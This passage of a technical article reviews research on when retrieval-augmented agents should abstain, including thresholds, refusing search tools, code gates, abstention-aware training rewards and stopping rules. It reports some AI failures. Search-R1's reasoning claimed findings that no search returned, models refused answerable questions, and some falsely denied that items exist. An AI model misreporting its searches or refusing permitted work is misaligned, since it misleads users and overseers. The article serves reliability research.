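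This limit assumes a perfect signal. If only half of the withheld answers are wrong, the system has to abstain on 500 questions to reach the same target, withholding 250 right answers. On the open version of Natural Questions, the models in Kotte's study were wrong 80% of the time on average, so a 10% error target would require abstaining on at least 78% of questions.

Kotte recommends checking this limit before choosing a method. If the limit is higher than the business can accept, no threshold will help, and the developer has to improve the search or the model, or accept more errors.

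### When the questions or documents change

A threshold chosen from past runs is reliable only while new runs resemble them. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) shows that a change in the mix of question types can make a fixed threshold too lax or too strict. Suppose the shop's agent gets 2% of its answers about delivery wrong and 20% of its answers about returns. If 80% of its answers concern delivery and the rest concern returns, its error rate is 5.6%. After the holidays, returns might account for 60% of its answers, which would raise the rate to 12.8% even though the agent hasn't changed.

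Kotte tested larger changes by calibrating the threshold on one dataset and using it on another. The error rate exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the threshold after each answer, based on whether it was wrong, also failed in 14 cases. A monitor that also received feedback on whether withheld answers were right never exceeded the target, because it abstained whenever it couldn't certify the error rate. Live systems seldom get this feedback, because normally nobody checks an answer the customer never received.

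Operators usually want the system to answer a minimum share of questions while staying below a maximum error rate. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) developed a method that either certifies that a threshold meets both requirements or reports that it can't. They calibrated it on SQuAD, whose questions are about Wikipedia passages, and applied it to NewsQA, whose questions are about news articles. The system had to answer at least 60% of the news questions, with at most 10% of its answers wrong.

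Liu and colleagues ran the test 1,000 times for each of two models, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Their method did not certify a threshold in any of the 2,000 runs. A simpler method, which treated its estimates as exact, reported a suitable threshold for Llama in 99.9% of runs, but the error rate among the answers it accepted was 27.8%, or 2.8 times the target.

Declining to certify a threshold was probably correct here. When Liu and colleagues checked the actual answers afterwards, they estimated that Llama could answer only 5% of the news questions within the error limit, and DeepSeek 21%. However, their method is very cautious. In simulations, it certified a threshold in 8 of 1,024 settings, compared with 583 for a version given the exact difference between the new and old questions. Failure to certify a threshold may therefore mean only that the developer has too little data.

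Some methods are designed to adjust the threshold as the questions change. Wang and colleagues estimate which type each new question belongs to and give more weight to past cases of that type. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) certifies a separate threshold for each known kind of input and switches to a stricter one for unknown inputs or after a drift alarm. Reweighting works only if each type of question is still about as error-prone as before. It wouldn't help if the shop changed its refund period from 30 days to 14, because the labels on past answers would be out of date. The shop would need to relabel its test questions and recalibrate the threshold.

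### When most questions are answerable

As with RINSE, a trigger can withhold more good answers than bad ones if most questions are answerable. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions are unanswerable, and the trigger fires on 26% of them and 5% of the rest, figures similar to those Chandradevan and colleagues report for a cross-encoder. The trigger correctly abstains on 26 unanswerable questions and misses the other 74. It also abstains on 45 answerable questions, so only 37% of its abstentions are on unanswerable ones. Those 45 are all false abstentions if the system would have answered them correctly.

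If the system would have answered all 100 unanswerable questions wrongly, this trigger gains 26λ points and loses 45, so it helps only if λ is above 1.73. With λ = 1 it loses a net 19 points, and with λ = 9 it gains a net 189.

A looser setting of the same cross-encoder catches 46% of unanswerable questions with a false alarm rate of 10%. The table shows how both settings perform as the number of unanswerable questions changes.

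| Unanswerable questions per 1,000 | Stricter setting: right / false abstentions | Looser setting: right / false abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 / 49 | 9 / 98 |
| 100 | 26 / 45 | 46 / 90 |
| 500 | 130 / 25 | 230 / 50 |

A help centre that covers nearly everything customers ask about is closer to the first row than to the last, where both settings look good. With 100 unanswerable questions, moving to the looser setting adds 20 correct abstentions and 45 false ones, so it is worthwhile only if λ is above 2.25.

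These figures count each question once. If the 5% applied to every search, an agent that searched several times would raise more false alarms.

### Sending the middle cases to another check

A single cutoff treats a borderline answer the same as one that is almost certainly wrong. With a three-zone rule, like Noël's for HFER, the agent answers when the score is high, abstains when it is low, and does something else when it is in between, such as running a slower check.

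The cost rule shows how wide the middle zone should be. Suppose the extra check lowers the score by k points and always correctly identifies whether the draft is right. The system then sends right drafts and withholds wrong ones, for an expected score of q − k. Checking is better than abstaining if q > k, and better than answering immediately if q < 1 − k/λ. With k = 0.2 and λ = 1, the system should check drafts whose chance of being right is between 20% and 80%. With λ = 9, the zone extends from 20% to about 98%. Real checks are sometimes wrong, so their zone should be narrower.

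*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) tests a system of this kind. A verifier called Jev estimates the probability that the evidence supports a claim. If the probability is high or low enough, Jev's verdict stands. Otherwise, the claim goes to a frontier language model. To keep claims from influencing the threshold that decides their own route, the study divides 495 claims into five groups, picks the best confidence threshold on four of them and applies it to the fifth, repeating this until each group has been held out once.

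The middle zone can have extra conditions. *Multi-Stage Verification-Centric Framework for Mitigating Hallucination in Multi-Modal RAG* (2025) accepts an answer immediately if a verifier gives it a confidence of 1.0. Between 0.9 and 1.0, the context must also support the answer, and repeated attempts must agree. *BELIEFRAG* (2026) abstains only when confidence is low, the evidence is inadequate, and there is no useful search left to try.

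A second check can make a loose first trigger practical. In a set of 1,000 questions, 100 of them unanswerable, the looser cross-encoder setting flags 46 unanswerable questions and 90 answerable ones. If a second check judged 80% of each group correctly, the system would make about 37 correct abstentions and 18 false ones, compared with 26 and 45 for the stricter setting alone. This would require 136 extra checks. The 80% figure is invented, and a developer would have to measure it on questions that the first trigger had flagged, because those are likely to be harder than average.

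## Which component should enforce the decision?

A threshold has no effect until some component acts on it. A developer can put the decision in four places.

| Place | What the developer must control | How an unsupported answer can still get out |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction in the prompt | The prompt | The model misjudges the passages or answers anyway |
| A message from the search tool | The tool's output | The detector misses the gap, or the model answers from memory |
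| Training | The model's weights | The model hasn't learned to recognise this kind of gap |
| Code that blocks the answer | The path from the model to the user | The detector misses the gap |

When a prompt or training enforces the decision, the model itself has to detect that the passages are insufficient. A tool message or a block in code relies on a separate detector, which the developer can test and replace without changing the model.

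### Telling the model to abstain

A prompt is the easiest option to implement and works with any model, including one behind an API. Chen and colleagues tested prompting on 12 open models with 135 million to 32 billion parameters. They told each model to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer, then gave it 300 cases with sufficient evidence and 300 without. The table shows some of the results.

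| Model | Insufficient cases answered | Sufficient cases refused |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 99.3% | 0.3% |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 82.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.3% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 53.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 48.7% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.7% | 27.0% |
| Phi-4 | 40.0% | 18.3% |

Even the best of the 12 models, Phi-4, answered 40.0% of the cases it should have declined. Models that declined more often tended to refuse more questions they could have answered. Qwen3-14B, for example, answered fewer insufficient cases than Qwen3-32B but refused more than twice as many sufficient ones.

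None of these was a frontier model, but Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, found similar problems in stronger ones. They took questions that leading models could answer and had language models introduce a flaw, such as a contradiction, a missing fact or a false premise. More than 30 models then had to answer each question or give a code for the reason they couldn't. Claude 4 Sonnet had the best refusal accuracy with a single document, at 73.0%, but scored only 36.1% with several documents, where DeepSeek-R1 was best at 47.4%.

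Those figures understate how often the models refused, because a refusal counted only if it came with the right code. GPT-4o missed 4.3% of the single-document cases that called for a refusal, but it also refused more than 60% of the cases it should have answered, where the flaw was minor enough to resolve. Models that missed fewer refusals tended to make more false ones (a correlation of −0.78). Allowing Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 more reasoning tokens raised its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point.

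Newer models aren't reliably better than these, which date from 2025 or earlier. In *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested 27 models on questions about the game *Minecraft*, including 300 about features added after the date of the wiki pages the models could search. Neither a model's size nor its release date was significantly associated with how often it responded that it lacked the answer. The *RefusalBench* prompt, which limits models to the supplied passages, made them decline many answerable questions.

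Thakur and colleagues also let each model judge whether its passages were sufficient and request up to two more rounds of retrieval. This significantly lowered the rate of correct abstention in 30 of 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting, while average accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. All these tests used evidence with gaps or visible flaws. Prompted models have even more trouble rejecting a fluent passage that contains a false answer.

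### Letting the search tool report a failure

In their Wikipedia test, Chandradevan and colleagues also tried a search tool that could return a refusal instead of irrelevant passages. They used the agents as released. An agent could search up to eight times, and the tool's description did not include the possibility of a refusal.

The researchers first used a perfect detector so that detection errors wouldn't affect their measurements of the agents' behaviour. It fired on every search for a question whose supporting passages they had removed, and never fired when the index was intact. They tested five forms of refusal. The table gives the average abstention rate on unanswerable questions for Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5.

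| What the tool returned | Abstention |
|---|---|
| The usual passages | 24.4% |
| The usual passages after a low-confidence warning | 29.2% |
| An empty list | 79.4% |
| A bare code for "no result" | 79.5% |
| The code and an explanation | 83.7% |
| The code, the explanation and advice on what to do next | 92.5% |

The explanation read "No reliable results were found for this query" and added that the index might lack the information. The advice was to try a different query, or to answer "unknown" if the search results couldn't answer the question. With the explanation, these three agents' wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5%. When the researchers instead kept the ordinary tool and added a prompt instruction to answer "unknown" if there was no supporting evidence, abstention reached only 32.3%.

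The warning did little because the agents could still read the passages that followed it and used them. Labeling doubtful passages but leaving them in the context probably won't prevent many errors.

The averages combine results from agents that behaved very differently. With the explanation, Qwen3-32B abstained on nearly every unanswerable question, but Haiku abstained on only 34.2% of those from Natural Questions. Adding the advice raised Haiku's rate to 69.6%. A developer therefore has to test the wording on the model that will receive it.

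### When the agent answers anyway

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 barely responded to the tool. The explanation raised their average abstention rate from 1.4% to 3.2%, while the prompt instruction raised it to 17.3%. After a refusal, they usually answered from parametric knowledge. They answered 39% of the unanswerable questions correctly without any supporting passage and gave wrong or hedged answers to about 43%.

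Although the prompt produced more abstentions, many of them replaced right answers. This was clearest for Opus on Natural Questions:

| Opus 5.5 on unanswerable questions | Ordinary tool | Ordinary tool with prompt instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 0.4% | 21.4% |
| Right from memory | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Wrong or hedged | 52.9% | 50.6% |

The instruction added 21 points of abstention but removed only about two points of wrong or hedged answers. That is a poor trade for stable public facts but a reasonable one for a shop's refund period. Sonnet lost fewer right answers, so the effect also depends on the model. Chandradevan and colleagues combined the prompt with the tool refusal only for the Qwen models, so it is unclear how well the combination would work for Sonnet or Opus.

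Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to use search, abstained on less than 1% of unanswerable questions when the tool returned the explanation. The refusals mostly made it search more, from 2.9 to 4.6 times per question on Natural Questions. In 72% of the episodes that ended in a wrong answer, its reasoning reported a finding that no search had returned. After four refusals in a row, for example, it wrote that it had found that Polonius was the father of Laertes. That is true in *Hamlet*, but the tool had returned nothing to support it. An operator relying on the agent's own account of its searches would have thought the tool was working.

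### The same message with a real detector

A deployed tool doesn't know which questions are unanswerable. Chandradevan and colleagues therefore tried four realistic triggers that use only the query and the returned results:

- A logistic regression on 14 statistics of the BM25 scores.
- A cross-encoder that refuses if the best passage scores below a cutoff, set to allow false refusals on at most 5% of answerable calibration questions.
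- The same cross-encoder with a limit of 10%.
- A language model that judges whether each passage could support an answer. The tool drops the passages it rejects and refuses if none remain. This trigger has no limit on false refusals.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, with Natural Questions first and HotpotQA second in each cell. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the tool refused at least once.

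| Trigger | Recall | Answerable questions with a false refusal | Abstention on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 15% / 12% |
| BM25 scores | 16% / 37% | 5% / 7% | 26% / 26% |
| Cross-encoder, 5% limit | 26% / 39% | 4% / 6% | 29% / 32% |
| Cross-encoder, 10% limit | 46% / 61% | 8% / 11% | 45% / 45% |
| Language model judge | 61% / 71% | 28% / 34% | 54% / 57% |
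| Perfect detector | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 91% / 97% |

Qwen3-8B's abstention rose with recall in much the same way whichever trigger produced the refusals, so a developer could estimate how much a better detector would help before deploying it. A better detector would make little difference for Opus, since even the perfect one raised abstention by less than three points on either dataset.

The limits on false refusals also didn't carry over reliably between agents. The researchers set the cutoffs using searches by Qwen3-8B, which usually searched once or twice per question. Haiku searched about six times per HotpotQA question, so the tool had more chances to refuse by mistake. The cross-encoder with the 10% limit gave Haiku at least one false refusal on 20% of the answerable HotpotQA questions.

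### Why scoring teaches models to guess

Search-R1's behaviour makes sense given its training, which rewarded it only when its answer matched the reference exactly, so saying "unknown" earned nothing. Most tests of language models create the same incentive. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, a right answer earns 1 point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0. A guess with probability q of being right earns q points on average. Guessing someone's birthday at random earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is still more than abstaining.

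*Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses this argument to prove that abstaining is never the best response under such scoring, however uncertain the model is about the answer. Of the ten popular benchmarks it reviews, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one gives partial credit. Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores higher whenever a search fails to settle the question. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) also traces some errors to an earlier stage of training. A model can learn grammar from repetition, but facts that appear only once lead to unavoidable errors. A small shop's refund period would probably be one of those facts.

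### Training a model to admit uncertainty

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) first have the model answer each training question. If its answer matches the reference, they add "I am sure" to the reference answer in the training example, and otherwise they add "I am unsure". After training on these examples, the model gives an answer and then states whether it is sure, so the system can withhold the answers it is unsure of.

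Zhang and colleagues tested the method on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters that are now old. On questions from subjects outside the training set, the method was usually better than ordinary training at ranking right answers above wrong ones, though not for every model. A variant that needs no reference answers samples ten answers to each question from the model and marks the half of the questions with the most varied answers as unsure.

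Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, change the reward instead. Their method gives a right answer +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. For each training question, the model writes a group of replies, and the training algorithm compares each reply's reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer, a two-level reward that gives −1 to everything except a right answer can't separate them. The three-level reward gives 1 to a right answer, 0 to an abstention and −1 to a wrong answer. The group's mean is then −0.5 and its standard deviation is 0.5, so the abstention has an advantage of 1 and the wrong answer has −1. If the group instead contains two right answers, one abstention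 and one wrong answer, the mean is 0.25, so the abstention is below average and training discourages it. The same reward can therefore encourage abstention on questions the model keeps getting wrong and discourage it on questions the model can often answer.

The table shows how Llama 3.1 8B did on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved passages in its context.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
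|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Version of R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Two-level reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-level, −0.5 for abstaining | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| Three-level, 0 for abstaining | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Three-level, +0.5 for abstaining | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The two-level reward produced the most right answers but almost eliminated abstention. With the standard three-level reward, the model gave about half as many wrong answers, and its share of right answers fell by less than four percentage points. Right answers fell further on the multi-hop questions in MuSiQue, from 26.1% with the two-level reward to 15.0% with the three-level one, while wrong answers fell from 73.7% to 15.9%.

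The reward for abstaining acts like the threshold in the cost rule. An answer's expected reward is 2q − 1, so if abstaining earns a, answering is better only when q > (1 + a)/2. The three settings in the table correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 gives the best balance, but they score the results as right answers minus wrong answers, which assumes that an error does as much harm as a right answer does good. On the table's figures, the +0.5 setting is better if an error does more than about 1.7 times that much harm. A developer who trains the threshold into the model has to retrain the model when the relative harm of an error changes.

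### Does the model learn about the passages or about itself?

Chen and colleagues object that this kind of training teaches a model the limits of its knowledge, not how to judge the evidence. Suppose a model has memorized a shop's 30-day refund period from an old web page, and the search returns only the warranty page. A reward based on the final answer gives +1 for "30 days", even though nothing in the context supports it. If the shop later changes the period to 14 days and the search fails again, the model has learned to give the outdated answer confidently.

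The objection applies directly to R-Tuning, which labels examples by what the model can already answer. It is weaker against TruthRL. When a model doesn't know the answer, its reward can depend on the passages in its context, so it may learn something about both its own knowledge and the passages. But the reward is the same whether the model takes an answer from the passages or recalls it from memory.

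Training data can teach a model to distinguish between what it knows and what the documents support. *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (Song, Sim and colleagues, 2024) introduces Trust-Align, a dataset of about 19,000 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected response to the same question and documents. The preferred response is an answer with citations if the documents support at least one of the correct claims, and a refusal if they support none. The researchers trained models with direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. Because the label depends on the documents, a model that knows the answer should still refuse if the documents don't contain it.

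The models needed refusal examples to learn when not to answer. Song and colleagues trained two Llama models without any unanswerable questions, and both answered every question in the ASQA test, although the documents supported an answer to only 64% of them. With the refusal examples, the newer model, LLaMA-3-8b, answered 56% of all the questions.

That total looks close to ideal but hides errors in both directions. The reported scores imply that LLaMA-3-8b refused about 32% of the answerable questions and answered about 35% of the unanswerable ones. The smaller LLaMA-3.2-3b refused only 11% of the answerable questions but answered about 58% of the unanswerable ones. Labelling examples by their documents answers the objection about what training teaches, but the trained models still make many mistakes.

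Other parts of the objection remain. A company that uses a closed model through an API usually can't choose the training reward. A company that can choose it has to repeat the training for each new model, and later training for another purpose may weaken the behaviour. Chen and colleagues suggest that a separate sufficiency score could supply part of the reward. The same score could control the system directly, without training.

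### Blocking the answer in code

A hard gate is a kill switch written in ordinary code. For a question about the shop's rules, the code might compute a sufficiency score, return a fixed abstention message if the score is below the threshold, and otherwise call the model. Another gate could hold a finished draft until it passes a groundedness check.

If the gate fires and covers every route to the user, the blocked answer can't reach them. The model can't ignore the decision, and wording that persuades the model has no effect on code that doesn't depend on the model's reply. The refusing search tool only withholds the passages. The agent can still respond, which is how Sonnet and Opus could answer from memory.

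On the unanswerable HotpotQA questions, the cross-encoder with the 5% limit triggered at least one refusal 52% of the time, but Opus abstained only 3.7% of the time. If code had ended the run at the first refusal, the system would have abstained on at least those 52%. It would also have ended the run on 1.7% of the answerable questions. Some of the blocked answers would have been right, because Opus can often supply facts that the index lacks. For a question about the shop's refund period, the gate is meant to block answers that don't come from the index.

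The gate guarantees nothing about the other 48% of cases, where the detector never fired. When Chen and colleagues put RINSE in front of their 12 models, most of the answers on insufficient evidence still got through. The gate saved 13.3% of generation time because the system never called the model on the cases the gate stopped. But a developer who reports that "the system can't answer without evidence" would be describing how the code is meant to work rather than how it performs.

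A gate also has to cover every way the agent can act, including tool calls such as refunds. If it checks each search but lets the agent reply without searching, the agent can avoid the check. The developer must decide what happens if the detector crashes or takes too long. If the code lets drafts through in that case, drafts that should have been blocked will go out during an outage.

A gate does worse than a tool message when the refusal is a false alarm. With the language model judge, Haiku received at least one false refusal on 52% of the answerable HotpotQA questions, but its accuracy across all the answerable questions fell only from 54.0% to 45.3%. After a refusal, it could still search again, use passages from another search or answer from memory. If a gate had ended each run at the first refusal, and false refusals had been equally common on questions Haiku would otherwise have answered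 correctly and incorrectly, accuracy would have dropped to about 26%. A gate can avoid some of that loss by blocking only the answer and letting the agent search again, as long as it checks the new passages before the agent replies.

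## When should an agent that keeps searching stop?

If a gate blocks an answer but lets the agent search again, the system needs a way to decide when to stop. The agent should stop and reply once the retrieved passages answer the question, or stop and abstain if more searching is unlikely to find an answer. *DeepSearchQA* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, describes the problem as distinguishing "I have not found it yet" from "It does not exist". For example, if a support agent searches twice for a shop's returns policy and finds only warranty pages, a reworded query might find the policy, or the shop may never have written one.

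Agents sometimes stop searching too early and sometimes too late. The error categories in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) include stopping before finding everything the question needs and the "rabbit hole", in which an agent wastes three or more steps on irrelevant pages or gets stuck in a loop.

### Checking every step of the question

Roh and Han (2026), in *HALT*, propose a rule for recognising complete evidence. Their August 2026 method works alongside an existing search agent and changes only when it stops:

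1. Before the search starts, list the claims that the evidence must establish, one for each step of the question.
2. After each search, have a small model compare every new sentence with every claim. It labels the pair MATCH if the sentence supports the claim, PARTIAL if it is on the right topic but doesn't establish the claim, and NULL if it is unrelated.
3. For each claim, keep the best label so far.
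4. Stop when every claim has a MATCH.

The table shows how this might work for the question "When was the director of *Parasite* born?" One claim identifies the director, and the other gives the director's year of birth.

| Search | New sentence | Director claim | Birth claim | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Parasite* won several awards in 2019. | PARTIAL | NULL | Continue |
| 2 | Bong Joon-ho directed *Parasite*. | MATCH | NULL | Continue |
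| 3 | Bong Joon-ho is a South Korean filmmaker. | MATCH | PARTIAL | Continue |
| 4 | Bong Joon-ho was born in 1969. | MATCH | MATCH | Stop |

A looser rule that stops at the first MATCH would end this run after the second search, without finding a year of birth. On HotpotQA, it stopped after the first search on 77% of questions.

### How much searching the rule saves

Roh and Han tested HALT on agents built on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions from each of three multi-hop datasets. In the main tests, each question had its own small pool of passages, including those that supported the answer. On 78 to 88% of questions, depending on the dataset, the 3B agent kept searching until it exhausted its budget.

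The savings depended on where the claims came from. Gold claims come from the dataset's annotations of the supporting facts. A deployed system doesn't have these annotations, so it has to generate the claims from the question alone. This table shows both versions for the 3B agent on HotpotQA, along with a plain limit on the number of searches.

| Stopping rule | Average search rounds | Exactly right answers |
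|---|---|---|
| The agent's full run | 5.71 | 30.6% |
| HALT with gold claims | 3.15 | 29.7% |
| HALT with generated claims | 4.69 | 30.5% |
| Always stop by round 3 | 3.00 | 29.4% |
| Always stop by round 5 | 5.00 | 30.9% |

With gold claims, HALT removed 45% of the search rounds but failed a non-inferiority test on accuracy, which required ruling out a loss of more than two percentage points. The measured loss was 0.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 0.8, so the true loss may well be small but could also exceed two points.

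With generated claims, HALT passed the accuracy test on all three datasets, but it removed only 18% of the rounds on HotpotQA, 17% on 2WikiMultihopQA and 2% on MuSiQue. The generated claims often named the wrong targets. On HotpotQA, the overlap between generated targets and correct page titles had an F1 of only 0.455. These errors add search rounds more than they reduce accuracy, because a claim about the wrong thing rarely gets a MATCH, so the agent keeps searching. When none of the generated targets overlapped with a correct title, HALT never stopped the agent early.

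Stopping by round 3 gave almost the same accuracy on HotpotQA as HALT with gold claims, and it requires no claims or extra model. Nearly all HotpotQA questions have two steps, so a limit of three suits most of them. A fixed limit should work less well when some questions need one search and others need six. On MuSiQue, which has longer questions, stopping by round 3 lowered accuracy from 7.6% to 6.6%.

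### Agents that stop too soon

The 7B agent had the opposite problem. It nearly always stopped before its budget ran out, but on 51% of HotpotQA questions, 64% of 2WikiMultihopQA questions and 79% of MuSiQue questions, HALT hadn't found a MATCH for every claim by the time the agent stopped. In some of these cases, the labelling model may have missed evidence that was present.

To find out, Roh and Han forced the agent to continue on those questions until every claim had a MATCH or it had completed eight rounds. Accuracy on these 511 HotpotQA questions rose from 16.2% to 32.3%. The gain was 26.2 points where the extra searches completed the evidence and only 2.7 points where they didn't. This means many of the original stops were premature.

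Most of this gain came from searching more rather than from stopping at the right moment. Using all eight rounds on the same questions gave 31.1%, only 1.2 points less than stopping at full coverage. HALT helped here mainly by identifying which runs to extend. That also worked with generated claims, which raised accuracy across all the HotpotQA questions by 7.1 points, compared with 8.2 for gold claims.

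HALT has no rule for giving up. When Roh and Han replaced the small pools with a search over all of Wikipedia, the 3B agent's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 30.6% to 10.9%. Even with gold claims, HALT found complete evidence on only 64 of the 1,000 questions. On the other 936, the agent carried on as usual and then answered, with 9.2% accuracy.

A developer could turn this into an abstention rule by declining to answer whenever a run ends without full coverage. In this test, the system would have answered 64 questions and got 25 right. It would have withheld about 86 right answers and about 850 wrong ones. That could be worthwhile where errors do serious harm, but 39 of the 64 answers would still have been wrong.

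### Agents that don't give up

Agents often recognise that a source is useless but keep using it. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) tested agents on sources that kept failing and found that they rarely acted on their own judgements of the evidence. The paper considered several explanations, including that the agents believed they weren't allowed to answer without evidence. Telling Qwen3-8B that it was allowed to made it stop earlier, but when it stopped didn't depend on what it had found.

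Telling agents their step limit did not reliably make them stop early. When the prompt included the budget and a running count, models of 7 to 8 billion parameters did answer, but 51 to 79% of their answers on a failing source came on the last permitted action. Doubling the budget from 8 to 16 actions moved the typical answer from the eighth action to the sixteenth and roughly doubled the number of calls to the failing source, with no gain in success. With an enforced stopping rule, the agents answered at the same point under both budgets.

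A budget therefore limits the waste but doesn't show whether an answer exists. In *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026), an agent that runs out of budget without an answer must write one from whatever it has gathered, so it has to guess when the question is unanswerable.

A better rule would stop when another search is no longer worth its cost. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) works this out for an agent that has put a question to a person and can search while it waits. If a search costs c, another one is worthwhile when

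c < q(k) × (η + w/a)

Here q(k) is the chance that the next search succeeds after k failures. A success saves the fee η for the person's answer and an average wait of 1/a periods, at a cost of w per period. Since q(k) falls with every failure, the rule amounts to a cap on failed searches.

Suppose the shop's index can answer 90% of customers' questions, and each search has a 60% chance of finding an answer if there is one. These numbers are invented, and the table assumes that searches succeed or fail independently of each other.

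| Failed searches so far | Chance that the index has the answer | Chance that the next search finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 54% |
| 1 | 78% | 47% |
| 2 | 59% | 35% |
| 3 | 37% | 22% |
| 4 | 19% | 11% |
| 5 | 8% | 5% |

If a search costs $0.50, counting the customer's time, and a success saves $5, the agent should continue while the next search has more than a 10% chance of success. It should therefore give up after five failures, or after two if the index could answer only half of the questions. A reworded query often returns the same passages, so real searches aren't independent and the chance of success probably falls faster than this. The agent also has to recognise each failure, which is difficult when a failed search returns a full list of passages.

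### More searching, less abstention

*DECLINECRAFT*, the October 2026 *Minecraft* benchmark by Thakur and colleagues, shows how extra searching can make an agent worse at abstaining when it lacks an answer. The benchmark has 300 unanswerable questions and 700 answerable ones. The models could search only a 31 March 2025 snapshot of the game's wiki, and Thakur and colleagues checked that it didn't answer the unanswerable questions.

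Each question begins with a short scenario based on the older pages. In one example, a player riding a horse across the plains asks how many armour points copper horse armour would provide. The search returns pages about horses and about leather, iron, gold and diamond armour, but copper horse armour was added after those pages were written. The scenarios make abstaining harder. Removing them raised the average correct abstention rate across ten models from 50.9% to 57.4%.

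Thirteen of the 27 models ran both with and without written reasoning before the answer, which makes 40 configurations. The table gives the averages. The last row shows results when a model could search again if it judged its first five passages insufficient.

| | Abstained on unanswerable | Denied the thing exists | Tried to answer | Accuracy on answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 17.1% | 32.4% | 50.5% | 24.3% |
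| One retrieval | 56.4% | 13.8% | 29.8% | 68.5% |
| Up to two further rounds | 46.4% | 17.5% | 36.1% | 69.3% |

A single retrieval helped on both answerable and unanswerable questions. Further rounds gained the equivalent of about six right answers on the 700 answerable questions but lost about 30 correct abstentions on the 300 unanswerable ones.

For example, when asked about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, gpt-oss-120b invented three types of it without retrieval. After one retrieval, it correctly replied that the context didn't contain the answer. After more searching, it found a page about the Magma Cube, treated the two creatures as the same, and described the Magma Cube's three sizes.

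The extra text seems to account for part of the decline. In a test of 11 models, retrieving ten passages at once instead of five lowered correct abstention from 56.8% to 51.7%, while further rounds lowered it to 44.9%. More passages give a model more chances to find something that resembles an answer. The prompt between rounds may also have contributed, because the model had to judge whether the context was sufficient and what was missing, but wasn't given the option of concluding that the answer wasn't there.

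Training models to abstain led them to answer fewer unanswerable questions but also to refuse many answerable ones. Trust-Align 3B, one of the models trained on Song and colleagues' refusal data, correctly abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions after one retrieval, compared with 35.7% for the model it was based on. But it tried to answer only 43.6% of the answerable ones. The comparison is a little unfair to Trust-Align models because they are trained to answer only from the documents, while *DECLINECRAFT* also accepts answers from memory.

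### Denying that the thing exists

With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 32B answered the armour question by saying that copper horse armour "is not a recognized item in the game" and would therefore provide 0 points, then gave the figure for golden armour. The correct answer is 4 points. Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial, in which the model asserts that something doesn't exist when its only evidence is that it hasn't encountered it.

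A premise denial can do more harm than an abstention because it gives the user false information. A player holding copper horse armour will know the reply is wrong, but another agent that receives it may not. In the shop, an agent with an old product list might tell a customer that the headphones she just bought were never sold there, and refuse the refund for that reason.

When the models had no passages, reasoning made premise denial more common. It significantly lowered correct abstention for 8 of the 13 models that could run with or without reasoning and raised it for none, with an average fall of 14 points. Across 3,404 matched pairs of responses, 372 changed from an abstention to a premise denial when reasoning was on, and 51 changed the other way. After one retrieval, reasoning raised correct abstention by an average of 11.6 points for the six Qwen3 models and lowered it by the same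 amount for the other seven.

These results partly depend on counting a premise denial as a failure. If it counts as an abstention, reasoning without retrieval no longer lowers the average rate, but one retrieval still raises it and further rounds still lower it. The strict count seems right for this benchmark, since a model can't infer from an old wiki that an item doesn't exist today. But the prompt didn't mention that the game might have newer items. Saying so could be an easy way to reduce premise denials, though Thakur and colleagues haven't tested it.

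The findings come from one game's wiki, and language models wrote the questions and labelled the responses. The labels seem sound, though, because the labelling model agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 96% of 70 responses.

### Does retrieval raise or lower abstention?

In 2024, Joren and colleagues reported that retrieval makes models abstain less, which seems to contradict *DECLINECRAFT*. Abstention fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o, and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

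Joren and colleagues counted abstentions across all questions in datasets of answerable questions, whereas Thakur and colleagues' abstention rate covers only questions that the wiki can't answer. The Gemini figures match those for FreshQA, a set of questions about changing facts, for which Joren and colleagues supplied web pages chosen to support the answers. Their rater judged the context sufficient for 77.4% of those questions, so a model that declines without these pages and answers with them is often behaving correctly.

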